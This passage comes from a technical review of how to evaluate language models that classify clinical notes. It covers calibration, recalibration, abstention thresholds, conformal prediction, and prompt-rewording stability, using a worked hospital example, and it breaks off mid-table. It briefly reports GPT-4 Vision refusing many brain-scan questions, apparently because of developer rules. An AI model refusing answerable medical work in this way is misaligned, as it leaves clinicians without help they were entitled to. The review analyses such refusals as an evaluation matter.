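Tahermazandarani and colleagues provide a useful check by calculating a single ECE per model across 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5's ECE was 0.040, with an accuracy of 83% and a mean stated confidence of 81%. GPT-4o's was 0.119, close to the figure in the table. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered half the questions correctly, with a mean stated confidence of 99%.

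GPT-5 was much less well calibrated when Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as correct. Its ECE rose to 0.600. Its mean confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69, but its accuracy fell much further, to 19%. The test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, which was just missing from the options. A model that could answer the original question might reasonably choose the closest remaining option instead of the new one, though it should then report very low confidence.

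Two confidence scores from one model can differ widely. In the same test, LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while the token probability of its chosen option averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 that each option would get if all four were equally likely.

Evidence from medical images is less encouraging than the exam results. Han and colleagues gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases based on ultrasound scans and ran each case 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the AUROC was 0.53 for the confidence it stated in its first run and 0.79 for agreement among the runs. The two methods were close for GPT-5 (0.72 and 0.74), and stated confidence did slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.71 against 0.67). No method was best for every model, so a hospital would have to compare them on the model it planned to use.

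Han and colleagues favour a mixture of the two, which multiplies the share of runs that chose a given answer by the average confidence those runs stated. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, the score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. The mixture had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, including 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro, but with only 94 cases, its lead over agreement alone could easily be due to chance. It also had the lowest ECE for GPT-5, at 0.098. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a smaller one, which helps any overconfident model. If the scores were spread evenly over the study's ten bands, with about nine cases in each, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.10.

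Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports no significant correlation between its confidence and its accuracy (−0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1). *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, which used real cases of hip impingement, reports a strong positive correlation. Both describe the result as calibration, but a correlation measures something closer to discrimination. Confidence that was always 30 percentage points too high could still correlate strongly with accuracy.

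*ConfidenceBench* includes newer models, but its 200 questions aren't medical. They cover spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that a model can't know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so newer models aren't always well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident, which suggests that the overconfidence of earlier models isn't inevitable in language models.

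None of the medical studies here tested a numerical confidence score from a model released in 2026. A hospital choosing a model at the end of the year can expect the best ones to be better calibrated than GPT-4o, but it has no published ECE for them on clinic notes.

### Recalibration

A hospital can correct a model's confidence scores without changing the model. The simplest way is to run the model on notes with known labels, calculate the share of answers in each confidence band that were right, and use that share as the new score. With the figures in the first table, 0.95 becomes 0.90, 0.80 becomes 0.70 and 0.60 becomes 0.50.

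The ECE on these 200 notes is now 0, but only because the hospital used the same notes to set the correction. The hospital needs fresh labelled notes to test whether the correction works. The new scores are also imprecise, particularly in the bottom band, where 20 right answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 65%.

Temperature scaling fits a single number instead of one for each band, so it needs fewer labelled notes. After the model has answered, the hospital applies the formula behind the temperature setting, with its power of 1/*T*, to the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It picks the *T* that best fits its labelled notes. With *T* = 1.5, the three confidence scores become about 0.88, 0.72 and 0.57, and the ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.03. The largest remaining gap, about 0.07, is in the bottom band, because no single value of *T* fits all three bands.

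Both corrections keep the answers in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.72. If right and wrong answers have the same score, as they did for almost every wrist X-ray that Gemini 1.5 Pro read, recalibration can make that score match the model's accuracy, but the score still can't be used to pick out the answers more likely to be right.

Testoni and Calixto tried a more ambitious correction on two reasoning models. They counted the words or word fragments in each model's reasoning, the questions it asked itself and the times it wrote "Wait", and fitted a formula that predicted from these counts whether the answer was right. They fitted the formula on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, its ECE was 0.014, better than the 0.051 they got from ten sampled answers, but its AUROC was lower (0.79 against 0.84). The comparison favours the formula because it was fitted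 using the correct answers and the sampling method was not. The test was also easy because its questions came from the same collection as those used for fitting.

Notes at a new hospital or clinic may differ from those used to fit the correction, which can make the corrected confidence badly wrong. A hospital that recalibrated "yes" and "no" separately on the original 200 notes would give every "yes" a confidence of 0.83. In the general neurology clinic, where only 4% of notes record the subtype, 12% of those "yes" answers would be right if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

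If the hospital knows how common the subtype is in both places, it can adjust the score. It converts the probability to odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and then calculates:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the subtype in the new clinic / odds of the subtype in the old notes)

For a "yes", the old odds are 90 to 18, or 5. The new odds are 5 × (0.04/0.96) / (0.60/0.40), or about 0.14, a probability of 12%. The adjustment fails if the new clinic's notes are also harder to read or follow another template, because sensitivity and specificity will then change.

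Changing the prompt can also shift confidence scores. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested models with several prompts for identifying where in the brain a patient's seizures began. Adding worked examples raised average confidence by 13.75% compared with a plain prompt, and adding reasoning written by an epilepsy specialist raised it by 21%. Unless accuracy rises to match, a correction fitted to the plain prompt will leave the new scores too high. Because these additions changed the prompt's substance, the results don't show whether rewording alone would shift confidence in the same way.

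None of these studies fitted a correction at one hospital and tested it at another, so a hospital that adopts someone else's correction should check it on its own notes. The check can be fairly small. If about 90% of the answers in the top confidence band are right, the hospital needs around 140 labelled notes from that band to measure that accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

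## Selective prediction: when the system should not answer

If each note has a confidence score, the hospital can try selective prediction. The hospital accepts answers that score above a threshold, and the system abstains on the other notes, which go to a neurologist. In 1970, C. K. Chow derived the best rule for abstaining by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for abstaining, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026).

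### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong:

coverage = accepted answers / all cases

selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

The hospital's three confidence bands give it three thresholds to choose from.

| Bands accepted | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk | Errors accepted | Notes sent to a neurologist |
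|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, middle and low | 100% | 76% | 24% | 48 | 0 |
| High and middle | 80% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 28 | 40 |
| High only | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10 | 100 |

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under it is the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The area under the hospital's curve is about 0.135 if notes within each band are ordered randomly. Ranking all 200 notes at random would give 0.24, the model's overall error rate. A perfect ranking, with all 152 right answers ahead of the 48 wrong ones, would give about 0.03.

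*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures selective classifiers against this perfect ranking. At 80% coverage, a system with this ranking would accept 152 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a selective accuracy of 95%. The hospital's system gets 82.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points lower.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at a risk of 100%, because that answer is the only one accepted. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead, which gives the hospital 28/200, or 14%, at 80% coverage. This change altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of the six datasets they tested. The choice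 between the two areas matters to researchers who compare methods, but a hospital that will use only one threshold can learn more from the matching row of the table than from either.

### Why the order of the scores matters most

Like the AUROC, the risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. The hospital's recalibration brought the ECE on these notes down to 0 but did not change the three rows of the table. The hospital must still move its threshold, because a threshold of 0.75 accepts the high and middle bands before recalibration but only the high band afterwards, when the middle band's score is 0.70.

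Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this in experiments on images. Temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly narrowed the gap to the perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, narrowed it most. (With three or more possible labels, temperature scaling can reorder some cases too, but the effect is small.)

Some corrections even make the ranking worse. If the notes in a band have slightly different scores and the hospital replaces each score with the band's accuracy, it loses the order within the band. If it then wanted to accept only half of the middle band, it would have to pick the notes at random.

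A better ranking needs new information about each case. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, had small language models write imaginary patient descriptions for each candidate diagnosis, then measured which descriptions most resembled the real case. On published case reports, the resemblance scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.760 for token probabilities. The method also changed the answers, raising average accuracy from about 50% to 96%, so the two AUROCs were calculated on different sets of errors. A separate commercial model measured the resemblance and may account for much of the improvement.

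Sharma and colleagues also point out that a low confidence score can have two different causes. The patient's symptoms may fit several diagnoses, in which case the remedy is more tests, or the case may be unlike anything the model handles well, in which case a person should take over. A hospital that records only "low confidence" can't tell whether to order more tests or hand the case to a person.

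### What a referral costs

Suppose a neurologist takes five minutes to check a note. Checking the low band would take 3 hours 20 minutes and correct 20 errors, or one for every two notes. Checking the middle band would take five hours and correct 18, or one for every 3.3 notes. In the high band, the neurologist would have to read ten notes to find one error.

Chow's approach turns this into a rule. The system should abstain when

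chance of error > cost of a review / cost of an error

If a wrong entry in the register takes 20 minutes to find and fix later, the limit is 5/20, or 25%. The low band (50% wrong) and the middle band (30% wrong) should go to the neurologist, and the high band (10% wrong) should not. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. The model's original confidence of 0.80 in the middle band implies an error rate of only 20%, so a hospital that trusted it would wrongly accept those 60 answers without review.

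The calculation also assumes that the neurologist is always right. If so, referring 40 notes would make the finished register 86% accurate. But notes that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. If the neurologist gets only 32 of the 40 right, the register's accuracy drops to 82%.

Models with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick to extract findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports, and compared the results with physicians' annotations. They set thresholds meant to keep errors to 10% of the accepted items. At those thresholds, 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's items needed review, compared with 59.3% of GPT-4.1's, although the models' overall scores were nearly equal. With a limit of 5%, every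 item from both models needed review.

Even after all that review, 12% to 13% of the accepted items were wrong, which is above the limit. Shrestha and Kim used half of their data to choose the lowest threshold that met the limit, and left no margin for chance. A hospital that copies this method should aim for a stricter limit than the one it needs.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels, built so that it contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. To use it for abstention, the hospital would:

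1. Collect *n* labelled notes that it did not use to build or tune the system. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one the score 1 − P(correct label), where P is the model's probability. The score is high when the model is badly wrong.
3. Choose the share of misses it will tolerate, α, and sort the scores from low to high. The threshold *q* is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
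4. For a new note, put every label with 1 − P(label) ≤ *q* into the set.
5. Accept the answer if the set holds exactly one label, and abstain otherwise.

Suppose the hospital uses its 200 notes as calibration cases and accepts a 10% miss rate. When the model is right, the score is 0.05 in the high band, 0.20 in the middle band and 0.40 in the low band. When it is wrong, the scores are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. Since 201 × 0.9 rounds up to 181, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, which is 0.80. A label therefore enters the set if its probability is at least 0.20.

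In the high band, the model gives one label a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, so the prediction set contains one label and the system answers. In the middle band, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, so the set contains both labels and the system abstains, as it also does in the low band. The result is the same as accepting only the high band.

When a set contains both "yes" and "no", the neurologist learns only that the system abstained. Sets are more useful when there are more labels. If the hospital asked for the exact subtype and the set contained two of the six subtypes, the neurologist would know which distinction to look for in the note.

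### What the guarantee covers

The share of sets that contain the correct label is their conformal coverage, which is different from the share of cases the system answers. The guarantee is that, for a new case,

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, though poor scores produce sets too large to be useful. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same pool of notes meet this condition.

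The probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so it is not a guarantee for any particular patient. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is still 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit errors among the answers that the hospital accepts. A set with both "yes" and "no" always contains the correct label, so every miss falls on the notes where the system answered. If half the sets hold both labels and half hold one, and conformal coverage is exactly 90%, then 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. The hospital does better only because many of its scores are tied, which raises conformal coverage on its 200 notes to 95%.

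Coverage also depends on which cases happen to be used for calibration. With 1,000 calibration cases, conformal coverage on future cases will usually be between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. For 200 cases, their formula gives a range of about 86% to 94%. The hospital could extend the guarantee to patients over 65 by setting a separate threshold for them, but with only 20 of their notes for calibration, the range would be about 75% to 99%.

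A change in the cases or the system, such as notes from another clinic or an edited prompt, can break the guarantee. Ordinary thresholds have the same weakness. When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on altered pictures and on cancer slides from a different hospital, selective accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking would give, because the models made more of their errors with high confidence.

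Conformal coverage can vary considerably between models and specialties, as results on medical exam questions show. Testoni and Calixto built prediction sets from 20 sampled answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% overall, and a biomedical version of Llama reached 90.1%, though only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5% and missed the target in all six specialties. The paper attributes this to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions, but overconfidence alone can't break the coverage guarantee. Another possible reason is that the set may be unable to include a correct option that never appears among the 20 samples.

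A hospital can test whether the error rate among accepted answers is below a chosen limit. In the high band, 10 of 100 answers were wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, a sample of 100 would contain 10 or fewer errors about 10% of the time. The hospital can therefore claim with about 90% confidence that the error rate is below 15%, but it can't claim that the rate is below 10%. If it tries several thresholds and keeps the best, it needs a stricter test for each, because one of them might pass by luck.

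### Abstaining, saying "I don't know" and refusing

With a threshold, the model still produces an answer, but software outside the model decides whether to show it. The hospital can change the threshold later without changing the model. A model can also write that it doesn't know, either because the prompt allows it or because its developer trained it to. In that case the hospital has no threshold to adjust, and rewording the prompt may change how often the model declines to answer.

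Training a model to abstain may not help as much as it seems to. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared models trained to abstain with abstention methods that need no such training. It found that the trained models' apparent advantage came largely from better answers, and that they were not much better at choosing when to abstain.

A developer may train a model to refuse certain medical requests, whether or not it could answer them correctly. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 Vision refused many questions about brain scans, while other models answered every question regardless of confidence. The refusals may have reflected the developer's rules more than doubt about particular scans. An evaluator who counts them as abstentions could wrongly conclude that the model declines to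 answer when it is uncertain.

A model can also say "I don't know" to a question it wasn't asked. If a note gives no subtype, the correct answer to the hospital's prompt is "no", so the hospital shouldn't count "I can't tell which subtype the patient has" as a sensible abstention.

### How medical models do when they may abstain

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives no credit for a missing answer or a wrong one, so a model scores best by always guessing. If the hospital's system abstains on the low band, it gets 132 of the 200 notes right, and its score falls from 76% to 66% even though the answers it does give are more reliable.

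Deducting points for wrong answers can make abstaining better than giving an uncertain answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, the hospital's system scores 8 points by answering everything, 48 by abstaining on the low band and 60 by answering only the high band. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. The penalty should reflect how harmful an error is in the intended use, and a paper should state it before reporting the score.

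Some tests remove information so that abstaining becomes the right choice. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to delete details needed to answer exam questions from two medical collections. They tested each question with and without the deletion, and with and without an option to abstain. They also built conformal sets, calibrated on 30% of the questions, and treated larger sets as a sign of more uncertainty.

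Adding the option to abstain generally raised the models' uncertainty more than deleting essential facts did. This is worrying because only the deletion changes the information the model has about the patient. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Qwen models abstained slightly less often in reasoning mode.

Machcha and colleagues also asked people to judge whether abstaining was appropriate on a sample of the altered questions. They judged it appropriate in 77.55% of cases, but the model abstained in only 13.16% of those. When the model did abstain, the judges agreed 71.43% of the time. The paper is too generous in taking this as evidence that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, because a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The sample also seems to have been tiny, because all three percentages fit a set of 49 questions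 in which abstaining was appropriate for 38 and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) included MediQ, a collection of medical questions with insufficient information, and likewise found that models recognised almost none of the cases in which they should have abstained. Across the whole benchmark, large models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than much smaller ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so a hospital should treat the result as a reason to run such a test on its own model, not as an estimate of how that model will perform.

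A threshold on agreement can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how common such mistakes are in a system that samples eight answers to a question and, if they disagree, looks up medical documents and tries again. With the small model Qwen3-8B, all eight first answers agreed on 746 questions from a US-style licensing exam, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

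Wang and colleagues checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, then retrieved evidence against the shared answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Together, the two checks separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.70, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. A hospital could treat an answer that changes when the prompt is reworded as a similar warning.

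Their system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. It used a strict test to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate below 15% with high probability. The unanimous answers were already under that limit before any filtering, with an error rate of 13.4%. The system still rejected nearly half of them, partly because it had too few calibration questions to show that the limit was met. Wang and colleagues report that it could answer about nine in ten unanimous questions with more calibration data of the same kind.

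### Which patients the system abstains on

A model is likely to be least confident about unusual patients and complicated notes. This may be an advantage if a neurologist reads those notes promptly, because expert time then goes where it is most useful. If nobody has time to read them, the patients wait or drop out of the register, and a drug study that recruits from the register will enrol too many typical patients.

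The X-ray and drug-label tests by Shrestha and Kim show how uneven abstention can be. At the 10% error limit, both models had to send every finding that a radiologist had described as uncertain, with phrases such as "cannot exclude", to a person. On US drug labels, GPT-4.1 was wrong on only 2.3% of items overall, so a single threshold with a 5% error limit accepted everything. That included all the errors in the section on use in children, where only 74.3% of items were correct. When the researchers set thresholds for each section, no threshold could bring the errors in that section below 5%.

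Abstention can also lower accuracy for one group while raising it overall. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warns that this failure is easy to miss because the average improves. Suppose that, for the hospital's 20 patients over 65, the system is right on 3 of the 8 notes in the high band and 7 of the 12 in the low band. The next table shows what happens if the hospital accepts only the high band.

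| | All answers accepted | High band only | Notes sent to a neurologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 65 | 50% right | 38% right | 60% |
| Other patients | 79% right | 95% right | 49% |
| All patients | 76% right | 90% right | 50% |

The older patients need more reviews, and the answers that skip review are worse than before. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention is "far from a neutral fix", since uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. The 2020 paper also found that selective prediction can work well if a model starts out equally accurate for each group, so the problem isn't inevitable. The hospital should report coverage and selective accuracy for each group it cares about, even if the numbers are small.

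### What reviewers do when the system is silent

Most calculations of the benefit of selective prediction assume that clinicians decide referred cases as if no AI were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using 259 clinicians and cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and a conventional prediction model gave a score for each condition.

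The clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either every prediction or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system had a prediction to hide.

| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
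| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a hidden prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the conditions whose predictions were still shown, because those came to mind more easily.

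The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones. On the other hand, the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they caught every wrong one, whereas a real system would miss some. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, so training might help.

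The hospital's register could have the same problem. If the system leaves the subtype blank when it abstains, a researcher may take the blank to mean that the patient doesn't have relapsing-remitting disease. A label such as "not yet reviewed" would be safer. The accepted answers need a label too, because 28 of the 160 in the high and middle bands are wrong. A reader who knows that a neurologist checked the doubtful notes may assume that someone checked these as well.

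## Prompt stability: whether rewording changes the answer

The hospital's accuracy figure, confidence scores and threshold for abstaining all come from one wording of its prompt. A prompt stability test measures how many answers change when someone rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning.

### What counts as a rewording

Prompt stability is easily confused with other properties. The table separates them by what the tester changes.

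| Property | What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stability | The wording, but not the meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Repeatability | Nothing; the identical prompt runs again | The answer stays the same |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | Someone writes text designed to cause an error | The answer stays right |
| Response to a real change | A fact in the case, such as a new diagnosis | The answer changes if the new fact calls for it |

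*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a program to write paraphrases that expose a model's factual errors. The paraphrases are meant to keep the question's meaning, but because the program looks for wordings that cause errors, the model is likely to fail more often than it would with ordinary edits. Such a test helps find weak spots but is a poor way to estimate how often a colleague's rewording would change an answer.

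*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* measured repeatability and reproducibility, defining the latter much as the FDA's draft guidance does. Neither measure correlated with diagnostic accuracy on US medical licensing questions or on cases of real patients with rare diseases.

A tester can reword the instruction or the description of the patient. The instruction changes when a vendor updates its default prompt or a hospital edits its template. Each edit affects every patient, but the hospital can test the new version before using it. The description varies because one neurologist writes "RRMS" and another writes "relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis", or because patients describe the same pain differently. A hospital can't standardize all of that wording, so it needs a model whose answers don't depend on it. A model that is stable under one kind of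 rewording may not be stable under the other.

### Pairs that are hard to judge

Sentences with similar wording can have opposite meanings, as in "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", an example from *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026). Software that compares sentences by overall similarity may score this pair as nearly identical. If a tester accepted the two sentences as paraphrases, a model that correctly changed its answer would look unstable.

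Replacing a medical term with a synonym can change the model's answer, but it can also change the question's meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) lists pairs of questions about chest X-rays to which MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, gave opposite answers. In one pair, it answered "yes" when asked about a pneumothorax and "no" when asked about a collapsed lung. Another pair uses "lung collapse" as a paraphrase of atelectasis. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around the lung, while in atelectasis part of the lung itself loses its air. "Collapsed lung" can refer to either, so some of these opposite answers may come from ambiguous wording. In a less ambiguous pair, the model answered "no" when asked whether the lung is hyperinflated and "yes" when asked whether the X-ray shows signs of hyperinflation.

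*PSF-Med* attributes the flipped answers to tone, with casual questions tending to get a "yes" and formal ones that ask for "evidence" tending to get a "no". Two of its five examples show the opposite pattern.

A tester can shuffle a list of symptoms such as "cough, fever and headache" without changing its meaning, but has to keep the sequence of events. "She took the tablet and then developed a rash" suggests a reaction to the drug, while "she developed a rash and then took the tablet" does not.

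### Counting the changes

Suppose the hospital writes three paraphrases of its question and runs each on all 200 notes. Kolbeinsson and colleagues, whose own results come from a similar task, define two measures for this. Let *y*ᵢ₀ be the answer for note *i* under the original prompt and *y*ᵢₖ the answer under paraphrase *k*, with *K* paraphrases in all:

any-flip indicatorᵢ = 1 if *y*ᵢₖ ≠ *y*ᵢ₀ for at least one *k*, and 0 otherwise

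flip rateᵢ = (number of paraphrases with *y*ᵢₖ ≠ *y*ᵢ₀) / *K*

Averaging each over the notes gives the any-flip rate and the mean flip rate.

| Paraphrases that change the answer | Notes | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 0 |
| One | 30 | 30 |
| Two | 12 | 24 |
| All three | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 72 |

In the hospital's test, 48 of 200 notes flip at least once, an any-flip rate of 24%. Of the 600 answers to paraphrases, 72 differ from the original, a mean flip rate of 12%. (The model also gets 48 notes wrong under the original prompt, but these are not the same 48.)

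The any-flip rate can only stay level or rise as the hospital adds paraphrases. If each paraphrase changed 12% of answers independently, three would change the answer at least once on 32% of notes, and ten would do so on 72%. The hospital's 24% is lower than 32% because its flips cluster on the same notes. A study with ten paraphrases will still tend to report a higher any-flip rate than a study with three, even for the same model. The mean flip rate doesn't tend to rise with the number of paraphrases.

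Accuracy can stay at 76% under all four wordings despite these flips if each paraphrase produces as many new correct answers as new errors. The model would still not meet the hospital's invented pass mark, which allowed a rewording to change at most 4 of 200 answers.

Worst-case measures score the model on each note under the wording it handles worst. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a strict form of accuracy that counts a case as right only if the model is right under every paraphrase. If the model was right on half of the hospital's 48 unstable notes under the original prompt, it is right on 128 notes under all four wordings, and its strict accuracy is 64%.

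Alkaeed and colleagues measure worst-case instability, the share of cases that a model gets right under one wording and wrong under another. With two possible answers, this equals the any-flip rate. With more than two, it is lower if the model's answers to some cases change but are all wrong. A model that is wrong under every wording scores a perfect 0, so reports of this measure should also include the model's accuracy.

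The measures so far, apart from the worst-case ones, use the original prompt as the point of comparison. ProSA, a framework that Zhuo and colleagues published in 2024, includes a PromptSensiScore, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe as measuring disagreement among equivalent prompts on each case. For yes-or-no answers, a simple score of this type is the share of all pairs of wordings that disagree, averaged over the notes. Four wordings make six pairs. Three of those pairs disagree if one wording gives a different answer from the other three, and four disagree if the wordings split two against two. The hospital's score is 13%.

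The share of prompt pairs that disagree differs most from the flip rate on the six notes where all three paraphrases disagree with the hospital's original prompt. The flip rate on those notes is 100%, but only half the pairs disagree, because the three paraphrases give the same answer.

According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), ProSA found that larger models were comparatively stable and that adding worked examples to a prompt could help. Kolbeinsson and colleagues stress that larger models were not uniformly more stable.

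### Writing paraphrases and checking their meaning

The best paraphrases to test are ones the hospital's staff might use, such as earlier drafts of the prompt, the vendor's template, and versions written by colleagues who haven't seen the original. The hospital should finalize the list before it sees any of the model's answers, because otherwise it could drop the wordings that cause problems.

A language model can generate more rewordings. Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 200 medical exam questions in ten ways. It expanded or introduced abbreviations, swapped clinical terms for everyday ones and vice versa, reordered sentences, changed active voice to passive, reframed the question, changed the documentation style or format, and cut repetition. They instructed it not to change numbers, negation, timing, the side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. If a rewrite was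 too close to the original or to an earlier rewrite, the software tried again.

The next step is to check that each rewrite kept the meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The note documents relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis" entails "the note documents multiple sclerosis", but the reverse doesn't hold. Checking entailment in both directions would therefore reject a paraphrase that had lost the subtype, which a check in one direction could accept. For a yes-or-no prompt, the hospital can turn each wording into the statement that a "yes" would affirm.

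Alkaeed and colleagues screened the rewrites with three models trained to recognise entailment. A rewrite passed if at least two of the models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions and found little sign of contradiction. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the rewrites that passed.

| Stage | Rewrites remaining |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 2,000 |
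| Passed the entailment check in both directions | 1,776 |
| Accepted after clinical review | 1,761 |

The clinician rejected very few paraphrases, which suggests that the entailment check lets few bad ones through. But the clinician reviewed only paraphrases that had passed the check, so the low rejection rate doesn't show how many good ones the check removed. If the 224 that the check rejected included valid but unusual wordings, the final test was easier than real use would be. Relying on one clinician is another weakness, because clinicians are most likely to disagree about borderline cases.

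The hospital's list would be short enough for two neurologists to read every paraphrase and ask whether any note could deserve a "yes" under one wording and a "no" under the other. This would catch errors such as one in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, which gives "stethoscope" (the instrument) as a replacement for "auscultation" (the act of listening to the body).

### Separating rewording from noise

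An answer can change between two prompts simply because the software samples at random. The hospital should therefore use the same model version and settings throughout, fix the temperature if the vendor allows it, and run identical prompts more than once.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of *p* under the original prompt and *q* under a paraphrase. The chance that two independent runs disagree is:

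- one run of each wording: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- two runs of the same wording, averaged over both wordings: *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, giving the first with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. The disagreement rate between the two wordings, minus the average disagreement rate between two runs of the same wording, is (*p* − *q*)², which is 0 only when rewording has no effect on the probabilities. If *p* and *q* are both 0.7, the answers to the two wordings differ 42% of the time, but so do the answers from two runs of either one. A tester who ran each wording only once would attribute all of that disagreement to the rewording.

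The hospital has to rerun the paraphrases as well as the original. Suppose the model gives a particular answer with probability *p* = 0.5 under the original wording and *q* = 1 under a paraphrase. The two wordings disagree half the time, and so do two runs of the original. Subtracting only the original's noise would give an estimated rewording effect of 0, even though the paraphrase doubled the probability of that answer.

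If rerunning the hospital's prompts unchanged gives a different answer 3% of the time on average, rewording accounts for about 9 percentage points of its 12% mean flip rate. The any-flip rate grows with the number of runs, so it needs a separate baseline. To get one, the hospital can run the original prompt three more times and count the notes whose answer changes at least once.

Some studies avoid sampling. Alkaeed and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters and took the highest, so chance in sampling couldn't affect their results. Even without sampling, the computer running the model can affect the results. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave small medical models 91 questions on hormone disorders in children. They made minor changes to the prompt's sentence structure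 and, separately, ran the original prompt on a second computer with a different graphics card and a newer version of its software.

| Model | Accuracy, original and reworded | Answers changed by rewording | Answers changed by the other computer |
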